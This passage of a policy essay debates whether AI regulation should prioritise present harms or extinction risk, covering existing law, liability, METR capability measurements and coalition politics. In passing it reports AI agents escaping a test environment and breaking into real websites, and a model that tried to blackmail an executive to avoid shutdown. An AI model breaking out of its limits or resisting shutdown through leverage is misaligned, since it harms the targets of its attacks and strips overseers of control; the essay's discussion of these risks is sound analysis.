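There is evidence of present harms, which companies can dispute and outsiders can check, and there are people who can describe what happened. AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, has reported on the spread of data centres through European communities, the conditions of workers who train AI, and discrimination by algorithms. Its researchers also found that safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland did not effectively protect regional candidates, as Müller and Spielkamp recount in *Focus Attention on Accountability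 for AI*.

Nobody can check a probability of extinction in the same way. Müller and Spielkamp contrast the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can establish by repeated trials, with a poll of experts about an event that has never occurred. They object even more strongly to how some philosophers use the answers. If someone multiplies just a 1 percent chance of extinction by a virtually infinite number of future people, the result outweighs any harm to people alive today.

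This is a good objection to longtermism, but the consent argument does not depend on counting future people. A 1 percent risk to the 8 billion people now alive is 80 million expected deaths, which is more than almost any documented harm. The 1 percent figure is still in doubt, so the advantage of present harms is that they are easier to prove. Even a legislator who thinks extinction is a fantasy has to answer a job applicant whom a computer rejected because of her age.

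### Laws that already exist

Wimbish and Dayen (2026) wrote in *The American Prospect*, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, that his warning had caused "mass panic", the worst possible setting for making policy. In the subtitle of their article, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, they asked why anyone would panic "when you could just use existing laws". Lina Khan had made the same argument two days earlier. Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, under President Biden. She wrote that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products" (Wright, 2026, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*). She later expanded the point in a newspaper article, which she discussed with NPR (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026, *Former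 federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*).

Under this approach, the agency that polices an activity also polices AI when someone uses it for that activity. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* gives two examples: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau checks that AI credit scoring follows fair lending law, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission checks that AI hiring tools do not discriminate. In 2023 the heads of these two agencies, along with those of the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's civil rights division, jointly declared that they had this authority and would use it, according to AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI Hearing, AI Experts Urge Congress to Listen*. Competition law applies too, because only a few firms have the data and computing power to build the largest models. Private citizens can also sue.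 Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* mentions lawsuits against AI companies for defamation and wrongful death, one of which was settled.

A hiring case shows how a remedy works in practice. In 2020 iTutorGroup, which hired tutors to teach English online, set its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The software rejected one woman who applied with her real date of birth. When she reapplied with the same qualifications but a later date of birth, the company offered her an interview.

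She complained to the EEOC, as any rejected applicant may do without hiring a lawyer. The agency investigated, found that the software had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants, and tried to negotiate. When that failed, the agency sued in federal court in 2022 under the law against age discrimination. The two sides settled in 2023, and a judge's approval made the terms binding. iTutorGroup had to pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants, stop asking for dates of birth and adopt new policies against discrimination. If the case had gone to trial and the applicants had won, the court could have ordered the company to hire them and to pay lost wages, doubled if the violation was wilful.

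Congress wrote the law, one citizen triggered its enforcement, and the company could not refuse the result. This is a fuller form of democratic control than any consultation. But the case was unusually easy, because the software followed a rule so simple that it barely counts as AI, and the applicant discovered it by changing one line of a form. A modern system that scores thousands of features would be much harder to catch, which is why Gebru and colleagues put disclosure first. The process also took three years and produced an average of less than $1,825 per applicant.

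In AI Now Institute's *AI Could Disrupt the Election*, Sarah Myers West, managing director of AI Now, a research group that studies the industry's power, warned that many agencies would need more funding to take on AI and that court challenges were eroding their authority. Yet in AI Now Institute's *How Judges, Not Politicians, Could Dictate America's AI Rules*, she calls existing law "the more straightforward path" to rules for AI. Agencies can use existing law to take companies to court now, without waiting for Congress to agree on what superintelligence is.

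### Responsibility for what machines do

Saying that AI could wipe out humanity casts the machine as the culprit. Gebru and colleagues argued that such language "misattributes agency", and that accountability belongs with the builders of AI, not with "the artifacts". If people see a harmful act as something the AI did, they may stop asking who trained the system, who connected it to a network and who profited.

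The incidents of 2026 support this concern. Headlines said that a Meta model or Google's Gemini had hacked a company, but in the Meta case people had left the connection open. Even OpenAI's agents, which found their own way out, were hacking because OpenAI had chosen to test that ability.

The makers of a machine are still responsible for it when it acts in ways they did not intend. Courts have long held the keeper of a tiger liable for whatever the tiger does, however careful the keeper was, because everyone knows that tigers act on their own. Olle Häggström's comparison of Sam Altman to a reckless taxi driver also puts the blame on a person. The criticism applies best to people who talk about superintelligence as if no one were responsible for it.

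### Who defines the danger

The science writer Philip Ball objects to the public's deference to AI developers. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), he describes a BBC interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. When Hinton called a greater than 10 percent chance of extinction "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks most reporters assume that the people who make the technology must know best, and he would challenge the framing rather than the number.

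The framing of AI's dangers determines which questions reach a parliament. Müller and Spielkamp argue that once people accept artificial general intelligence as inevitable, they stop asking what kinds of AI they want and who should build them, and ask only how to align it. The law professor Zephyr Teachout describes a similar effect on the law in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). If the danger is wholly new, it seems to need wholly new rules, and companies have more influence over rules that have yet to be written than over rules that courts have applied for a century. Teachout lists what the AI companies have asked for: an exemption from the law against collusion, a federal agency that licenses large models, and a bar on states enforcing their own laws.

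Ball calls the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself", but he also traces it to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and to the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely. Where a warning came from also says little about whether it is true. (Whether the companies profit from it is a separate matter.)

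The way outsiders learn about the danger is better evidence for Ball's complaint. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public therefore has to take much of the assessment on trust, even though an outside body carried it out.

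Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, suggests that Congress rebuild the in-house technology office it lost in 1995 under the Republican speaker Newt Gingrich. Legislators with their own engineers would depend less on people in the industry, whether those people call the technology harmless or deadly.

### Fights that people can win

Residents can stop a data centre, and a union can bargain over how an employer uses software. If they win, they can see the result and have an organisation ready for the next dispute. Müller and Spielkamp write that the future of AI lies "in parliaments, workplaces, and communities", and that decisions made now should leave institutions able to face "whatever future arrives".

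Car safety rules are a precedent, since nobody had to win an argument about the future of transport before they were adopted. Teachout recalls that injured people sued manufacturers, and the lawsuits brought out new facts that helped to produce rules on matters such as seat belts.

But small victories do not always lead to broader control. A company that loses a planning dispute can build in the next county, and the town's victory does not affect what the company trains there. Rules on cars became national because legislators acted on what the lawsuits had revealed. Without similar national legislation, local campaigns against AI companies would give the public control only over the companies' sites.

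### The criticism of Bernie Sanders

In late April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". His guests included the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the computer scientist David Krueger. A few days later, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of the panel on their podcast and criticized them in detail. Their guest was Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University. Alex Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded.

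They were disappointed because they regard Sanders as an ally. Maréchal had been to an event he held a few weeks earlier with leaders of unions for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers, and thought it was "really on point" about employers using AI to break the power of labour. Hanna said that at the panel Sanders brought up jobs and data centres only in passing.

Hanna's most important criticism was about power. Tegmark had told Sanders that the world could have all the benefits of AI without superintelligence. She answered that this would leave a handful of companies as dominant as before, with the same influence over government. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would still own the computers after a ban on superintelligence, so the ban would achieve little for anyone whose main objection to the AI industry is its power.

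Sanders had also asked why countries had not agreed a treaty on AI, as they did on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Maréchal objected that nuclear weapons exist and governments have tested them, whereas superintelligence is hypothetical. She added that everyone understands that people build bombs and decide whether to use them, while the panel put "all the agency" in an imagined machine. Bender objected that arms treaties are promises by governments about their own conduct, but an AI treaty would be about what private companies do.

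Bender's objection is the weakest of these. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to control what private firms make, and inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. Governments can also ban a weapon before it is in use, as they did in 1995 with blinding lasers, which no army had deployed. But a ban on something nobody has built is harder to define and verify, so Maréchal's first point still has some merit. Her second point is correct about responsibility, but it makes the comparison more worrying, because a bomb stays in its silo until someone launches it, while OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July without anyone telling them to.

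Maréchal also said there was an "overwhelming scientific consensus" against the senator's fears. There is no such consensus, since the typical machine learning researcher in the 2022 survey put the risk at 5 percent.

### Whether AI is too weak to be dangerous

Bender went further than saying that Sanders had his priorities wrong. She said of superintelligence, "I think it's never gonna happen", and described AI agents as "synthetic text extruding machines" that people connect to other software, which results in random actions. The claim that AI systems are too weak to be dangerous often appears together with the claim that present harms deserve priority, but the two depend on different evidence.

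METR publishes the best-known measurements of what AI systems can do. It gives models tasks that skilled people have also attempted and calculates a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On most of METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models equalled or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

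Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system that set out to redirect its own development would presumably have to be good at such tasks, although Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too.

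Several analysts have checked how reliable the time horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were systematically wrong. If the same error applied to the latest figure of 27 hours, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a rise from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold, so equal steps on METR's chart do not represent equal amounts of progress.

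The most serious challenge comes from data on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the benchmark estimates of task length were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This gives some support to Hanna's complaint on the podcast that high scores on coding tests are weak evidence about the real world.

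The systems can still do harm, and they have already attacked real computers, whatever they would have scored on a test. Wimbish and Dayen note that agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and that *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before the Hugging Face break-in.

The incidents also weaken another of Bender's replies. Tegmark had described an experiment in which an AI model tried to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Bender answered that Anthropic had been writing "interactive fiction" with its model, and that the threat was just the resulting text. But Google said that Gemini had mistaken the websites it broke into for part of a test. A model with internet access can break into real websites even if it is only acting out a story about hacking.

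Bender replied to Tegmark's claim that the more intelligent species always ends up in control by pointing out that viruses and bacteria can kill people. This is a good reply, but it also means that a system can do enormous damage without understanding anything or being conscious, so proving that language models are stochastic parrots would not prove them safe.

The claim that AI is too weak to be dangerous is therefore false if it refers to break-ins like those of 2026. It is reasonable if it means that today's models could not take over the world, and even Evan Hubinger of Anthropic rates the risk from existing models as low. There is little evidence for it if it means that superintelligence will never exist. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly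 because of AI.

### The case for priority on its own

The case for putting present harms first could hold even if AI became extremely powerful. Müller and Spielkamp say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, including those from highly powerful systems, but they give priority to accountability for current systems. They argue that present harms are real, that people's rights do not matter less when weighed against a large number, and that speculation about superintelligence draws attention and money away from these harms. The evidence for this last claim is disputed.

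Müller and Spielkamp also have an argument for readers who care most about extinction. Human rights violations can weaken democracy, a weakened democracy is worse at cooperating with other countries, and countries that cannot cooperate cannot deal with an existential threat. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI and say that longtermists have neglected it, though they admit that the bias they suspect needs more research. If they are right, somebody who accepts Hubinger's 10 percent estimate could still start by addressing surveillance and discrimination, because a country that can't hold a company to account over a hiring tool is unlikely to do so over a superintelligence.

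The difficulty with this argument is that institutions built through lawsuits develop slowly. The iTutorGroup case took three years from the first rejection to the settlement. Lifland and colleagues expect that by some point in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers. Such institutions will arrive too late if that forecast is right, but building them now may be the best preparation available if it is twenty years too early. METR's measurements therefore matter to the priority claim because they bear on the date, not because they cast doubt on the seriousness of present harms.

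Present harms also support a narrower kind of control. They justify rules on hiring software, surveillance and data centres, because these already affect identifiable people, but they less easily justify a public veto over a model that nobody has trained yet. A campaigner who wants that veto needs an argument about risk, or about how thoroughly the technology would change society.

### After-the-fact law and irreversible harm

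Teachout argues that liability can help prevent extinction, even though nobody would be left to sue afterward, because it works mainly by deterring companies beforehand. Investors will not fund a product that could bankrupt its maker, she argues, so the company does not build it. If the company discloses the danger when it sells shares to the public, investors stay away, and if it hides the danger, the Securities and Exchange Commission can stop the sale.

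Two companies' plans to sell shares offer a test of this claim. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety", which fits her account. Anthropic, whose chief executive has warned publicly of catastrophe, went ahead with its sale. Investors knew about the danger but still bought shares in what Newsroom America describes as a "blockbuster IPO".

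Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $1 trillion, but the expected loss to shareholders is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The share price would reflect only a hundredth of the expected harm. If everyone died, investors would be no worse off for having owned the shares.

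Some existing law does act before an injury. The FTC can prohibit a practice that "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers". Khan also cites a 1934 Supreme Court decision about a sweet manufacturer, R. F. Keppel & Bro., which hid pennies in some of its wrappers so that children would gamble on finding one. Competitors who thought this wrong had to copy it or lose business. The court upheld the FTC's order to stop, even though the practice was not a crime. Khan thinks the same reasoning could apply to an AI company that does something dangerous knowing that its rivals will have to follow.

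Consumer law would be easier to use against repeated break-ins than against extinction. After the incidents of 2026, a regulator could plausibly show that another company's carelessness was likely to injure somebody. A 1 percent chance of extinction is not "likely" in any ordinary sense, however terrible extinction would be. Consumer law also applies less readily to a model that a company trains and runs only on its own premises. And enforcement depends on regulators being willing to act, but Donald Trump has dismissed the warnings. Teachout would therefore rely on state attorneys general and private lawsuits too, so that a company that captured one enforcer would still face others.

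Neither Teachout nor Khan thinks existing law is enough. Teachout wants additional safety laws, and in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Khan called on Congress to help regulate AI. Medicines are already subject to both safety regulation and lawsuits. A regulator examines a drug before anyone can sell it, and Teachout notes that lawsuits have forced manufacturers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. After an irreversible catastrophe, lawsuits could not make up for what a regulator missed, so whoever examined the AI system beforehand would have to be right the first time.

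## The argument that both concerns support the same controls

Some campaigners refuse to rank the two dangers because they believe both come from a few companies racing one another for profit, with hardly anyone outside able to make them stop. On this view, the same pressure leads companies to put unreliable chatbots into schools and to train more capable models before anyone knows how to control them. Rules that made the companies answerable to the public would then reduce both dangers.

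Phillips made this case in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* in September. Phillips argues that people who dismiss every warning about AI have drawn the wrong moral from the story of the boy who cried wolf, because the wolf in the story is real. Some warnings also come from outside the industry. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned of a systemic risk to the banks. His warning supports Phillips's more modest claim that AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics admit, even if extinction is implausible. Phillips wants labour power and state regulation to form "a pincer movement" against these dangers.

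Maya Handa made a similar case to the people who worry most about extinction. In November she posted *I was Zohran’s campaign manager* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Writing as themayadecline (2026), she calls the fight for AI safety "a campaign to put significant checks on corporate power". Handa took over Zohran Mamdani's campaign for mayor of New York in 2025, according to Newsmax's *Zohran Mamdani Names New Campaign Manager* (2025). She now advises Guardrails Alliance, whose political action committee Wimbish describes as a way for progressive groups to counter the AI industry's election spending.

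She argues that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, would cost the companies money, so they will resist it. She includes Anthropic, which has now sold shares to the public. Rules against denying people health benefits, replacing workers without compensation or putting chatbots in schools would also cost them money, so the two campaigns have the same opponent. But this doesn't show that the same controls would address both concerns, since a law can cost a company a great deal without making a catastrophe any less likely.

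### Competition and corporate power

The economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas describe how competition can cause a present harm that no single company intends. They call it "the AI layoff trap", according to *When the Algorithm Comes for You*. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings, but its rivals share the loss when that worker stops spending.

Suppose twenty firms compete in a market. Each can save $20,000 by replacing one worker, whose lost spending will cost the market $40,000 in sales. A firm that replaces its worker bears only a twentieth of that loss, or $2,000, and comes out $18,000 ahead. If all twenty replace a worker, each saves $20,000 but loses $40,000 in sales ($2,000 for each of the twenty workers), leaving it $20,000 worse off than if no firm had replaced anyone.

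The race between AI developers works the same way, since a company that delays a model for more safety tests bears the whole loss while everyone shares the benefit. In both cases, a rule that binds every firm removes the advantage of going first, so both camps have a reason to prefer legislation to companies' promises.

The example also weakens the claim that there is one cause. Competition and corporate power are separate problems, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. If a single firm owned the whole market, it would bear the full $40,000 loss and keep the worker. Monopoly would end this race but leave one company with even more power over everybody else.

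Campaigners on both sides still place most of the blame on corporate power. Garrison Lovely wrote in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* that the dispute over extinction hides a more meaningful divide between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it "more human". The AI Now Institute, which approaches the issue from the side of present harms, similarly accuses "tech oligarchs" in its executive summary, *Artificial Power*, of using AI to justify remaking government, work and the energy system in their own interests.

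In a Common Dreams essay supporting the common cause, a veteran peace campaigner points out that an AI system could obey a dictator or a military command perfectly and still be a disaster for humanity. Rules that restrain only private companies would not prevent that.

### How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects the two concerns more closely in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes a decisive path to disaster from an accumulative one. On the decisive path, a very capable system causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The standard example is a superintelligence told to make as many paper clips as possible, which kills people because they might switch it off.

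On the accumulative path, many less severe disruptions weaken society over a long period "until some stressor event triggers unrecoverable collapse". These disruptions are the familiar social risks of AI: unaccountable systems, unfair bias, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and political, economic or environmental instability. Kasirzadeh compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together change the climate.

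For example, a government could use software to decide who receives health benefits, and the software could wrongly refuse thousands of people, who would never learn why. They would stop believing what the government tells them, and cheaply made fake recordings of officials would lead everyone else to doubt the government too. Banks and public offices would replace their clerks with AI agents, until few people could still do the work by hand.

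Then a cyberattack stops electronic payments for four days. A decade earlier, people would have complained and used cash. Now the finance minister announces that savings are safe, but fake recordings contradict her, so customers empty even sound banks. The benefits office can't pay anyone because its software relies on the same network. Shops run out of food, and an emergency government uses mass surveillance to restore order and keeps its powers permanently.

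The last step, which would make this an existential catastrophe, is the hardest to establish. Germany and Japan recovered after 1945 from far worse destruction, and one country could collapse without humanity collapsing. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, thinks an irreversible change is possible even if AI works as intended, because it could amplify the concentration of wealth until liberal democracy gives way to something else. That is a reason to worry that the change would be permanent, but it does not show that nobody could ever reverse it.

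Long chains of events are also less likely than they sound. If this one has six steps, and each has an even chance of following from the last, the whole chain has a probability of 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or less than 2 percent. There are many other possible chains, so the total risk could be higher. Breaking almost any link would still be worthwhile, because people wrongly refused health benefits, for example, need a right of appeal whether or not the banks ever fail.

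The comparison with greenhouse gases is imperfect. Emissions add to a single measurable quantity, but the harms from a biased hiring tool and a leaked medical record do not add up in any obvious way, and courts can repair some of the damage. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work. Without them, almost any harm could count as a contribution to existential risk, and a legislator would have no way to decide which to tackle first.

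Kasirzadeh's argument gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about software that denies benefits, but it gives people who care about benefits much less reason to support a ban on superintelligence, because a ban would leave that software running.

### Sorting the measures

Whether the two camps really want the same controls depends on the measure.

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophic risk | Relation |
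|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Brings wrongful refusals, leaks and scams to light | Brings escapes and break-ins to light before a worse one | Serves both |
| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff report misuse of data or workers | Lets staff report failed safety tests | Serves both |
| Outside inspection | Checks for discrimination and surveillance | Checks containment and dangerous abilities | Serves both |
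| Liability | Compensates victims | Deters carelessness, up to what the company can pay | Serves both |
| Bias audits | Detect unequal treatment | Very little | Mainly present harms |
| Tests for weapons capability | Very little | Detect help with pathogens or major cyberattacks | Mainly catastrophic risk |
| Limits on open models | May leave users dependent on large firms | Keep dangerous models from spreading beyond recall | May conflict |
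| Licences for a few developers | May entrench corporate power | Give regulators fewer firms to watch | May conflict |

The same controls can serve both aims only if legislators draft them broadly. A law that requires reports only of disasters would not cover a benefits system that wrongly refuses ten thousand people. A whistleblower law that protects only reports of illegal conduct would not cover a warning like Jacob Coxon's, since he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking the law. Inspectors could use the same right of entry for both purposes, but they would need different skills. Checking for discrimination requires comparing results for different groups of people, and checking for dangerous abilities may require testing a model with its safeguards removed.

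Some measures address only one of the two concerns. A bias audit, for example, might find that software shortlists 50 percent of the men who apply and 30 percent of the women, which makes the women's rate three-fifths of the men's. US regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. That comparison would not show whether the underlying model could help someone make a virus. Scientists have used generative AI to design complete viral genomes, as Common Dreams reports, and sixteen of the designs became working viruses that infect bacteria. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might stop someone from making a more dangerous virus, but it would not reduce bias in hiring.

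The two concerns conflict over open models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and no government can recall the copies. For someone worried about engineered pathogens, that is a strong reason to restrict publication. But open weights also let independent researchers look for bias without asking a company's permission, and let a school or a hospital run its own system instead of renting one from Google or Microsoft. Restricting only models with dangerous abilities would preserve many of these benefits, although people would still disagree about which models to restrict.

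Licensing poses the same problem on a larger scale. A regulator can watch five developers more closely than five hundred, but the five would face less competition and have more money for lobbying. The Common Dreams essay suggests a way to make licences serve both aims. It calls for a moratorium on new data centres for training the largest models until their developers meet safety, environmental, labour and transparency standards. A company that wanted to train a larger model would then need a single permit with conditions from both camps.

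Construction workers would bear some of the losses from such a moratorium. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) reports that blue-collar and white-collar workers are increasingly on opposite sides of the issue. It also suggests that the building unions could use their position to demand safety, job protection and a share of the profits, which would ally them with the people who now oppose data centers.

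### The two assemblies of autumn 2026

Two public meetings, five weeks apart, show how far the camps have come together. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke, as did Greg Casar, Sanders's partner on the bill to ban superintelligence. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders called on Donald Trump to negotiate a treaty with China that would pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party and cut off its supply of American chips. The two men agreed about the power of the technology companies but offered opposite policies on China. A treaty needs China's cooperation, which Bannon's measures would make harder to get.

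The assembly grew out of 33 principles that the institute had published in March (NPR, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*, 2026). They include keeping humans in charge of AI, holding companies accountable and avoiding concentrations of power. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign about the risk of human extinction. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026).

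The AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union, a progressive media organisation, hosted the People's AI Assembly in New York on 19 October. The speakers included Mamdani, by then the city's mayor; the former competition regulator Lina Khan; and the writers Arundhati Roy, Karen Hao and Naomi Klein. According to news reports collected on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres. He also argued that the rapid spread of AI was not inevitable and that public officials should hold the companies accountable. Klein described the resistance to AI as "really a resistance to oligarch power" in Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026).

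None of the main speakers appeared at both events, and the demands were different. The Washington demands were mostly about whether anyone should build more powerful systems, while Mamdani's were about where the industry may build and who is accountable for it. The language at the two events was much more similar. Bannon told his audience that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", a line that would have fitted easily into Klein's speech. *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Mamdani had also called the summer's AI news "incredibly alarming" the day before the Washington event.

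The demands may overlap more in their effects than in their wording. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres. A moratorium on building them that a mayor supports because of electricity bills could therefore also slow the development Sanders wants to pause, provided it covered far more than one state.

### Allies with different reasons

Funding is the most sensitive question for such a coalition. Much of the money for AI safety has come from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good with limited resources. One of their main funders, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Critics of corporate power therefore have reason to be wary of allies whose funders have had a stake in the industry. If Nathalie Maréchal is right that Sanders's April panel shifted responsibility from people to an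 imagined machine, an alliance with those who describe AI this way could draw attention away from the companies even while it attacks them.

Jeff Hauser runs the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) challenges the funders to prove that they mean what they say. He argues that people who truly expect AI to threaten humanity should accept policies they would not otherwise choose, just as cancer patients accept chemotherapy despite what it does to the rest of the body. This is a fair test of sincerity only for policies that would reduce the danger, since someone can sincerely fear extinction and still doubt that a bias audit would prevent it. The argument also applies to the left, which would have to accept unwelcome allies if it took the harms of AI as seriously as Hauser wants the funders to.

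Supporters of a coalition can reply that its members need to agree only on measures. A union that opposes automated management and a researcher who fears extinction could both vote for outside inspection. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. People may all want to protect an endangered species, for example, some for its beauty and others for its usefulness, without settling which reason is correct. Blix's *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* gives industry critics another reason to work with people whose forecasts they reject. Blix argues that if all the hype vanished overnight, hardly any problem would be solved, because the political projects behind AI would remain.

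Allies who support the same controls may still disagree about what to do first. On 5 October, New York's city council held a hearing on AI after Coxon's resignation and the summer's break-ins. The city's branch of the Democratic Socialists of America, Mamdani's organisation, rallied outside. The notice for New York City DSA's *Rally* (2026) dismissed the new bills on the agenda as vague and urged the council to pass existing proposals against "real harms" instead. Legislative time is limited, so even allies who support all the same bills can compete over which ones pass.

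Bargaining puts more strain on a coalition, because allies with different reasons will accept different trades. In *The Flood*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht describes a draft federal law that offered real safety gains but would have overridden many state laws on AI development. He writes that prominent safety groups forcefully rejected it. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements that ignored its safety merits and linked the loss of state laws to civil rights violations and school shootings. To anyone who cares mainly about present harms, this opposition looks like loyalty. Leicht regards it as a missed opportunity, and in *The Devil You Know* he urges safety advocates to make this kind of bargain with the technology industry's allies on the right.

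He had already warned, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, that a mass movement would confuse the policy debate with misguided proposals. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues almost the opposite, that safety experts raised the alarm before they had built a coalition that could turn public anger into political action. Both could be right, since a larger movement has more power to pass a law but less control over what the law contains. The other half of the coalition would face the same choice if a bill set strict rules for data centres and automated hiring but no limits on superintelligence.

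## The argument for resilience instead of control over development

The campaigners who negotiate over such bills at least agree that the law should restrain the companies that build AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, think that limiting who may build it would probably make people less safe. They would focus instead on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and corrected parts of it in 2026.

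Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it does not mean mundane or predictable either.

Narayanan and Kapoor based their forecast on the gap between inventing a method and getting people to use it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of the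 tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is how doctors treat sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes could do this much harm, which would give society time to build defences.

### Why they distrust estimates of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government that restricts people because of a forecast must be able to explain the forecast to them. An insurer can justify its forecast with past accidents among similar drivers. Sherlock Holmes can put his chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. They argue that extinction by AI has no similar past events to count and no reliable theory to reason from, so estimates of its probability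 rest on personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers".

These judgements vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to change one another's minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the experts gave 12 percent or more. The median forecaster with a strong record gave 0.38 percent, and a quarter of these forecasters gave a figure close to zero. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade others.

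A good track record does not show whom to believe either. Imagine a perfect forecaster, who always reports the true probability, and a cautious one, who also knows it but never reports less than 1 percent. The cautious forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times over, yet their records would look almost identical. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only 1 event in 100, and then only slightly. Under a common scoring rule, the average gap between their scores is of the order of *ε*<sup>2</sup>, where *ε* is the 1 percent floor. The number of forecasts needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size:

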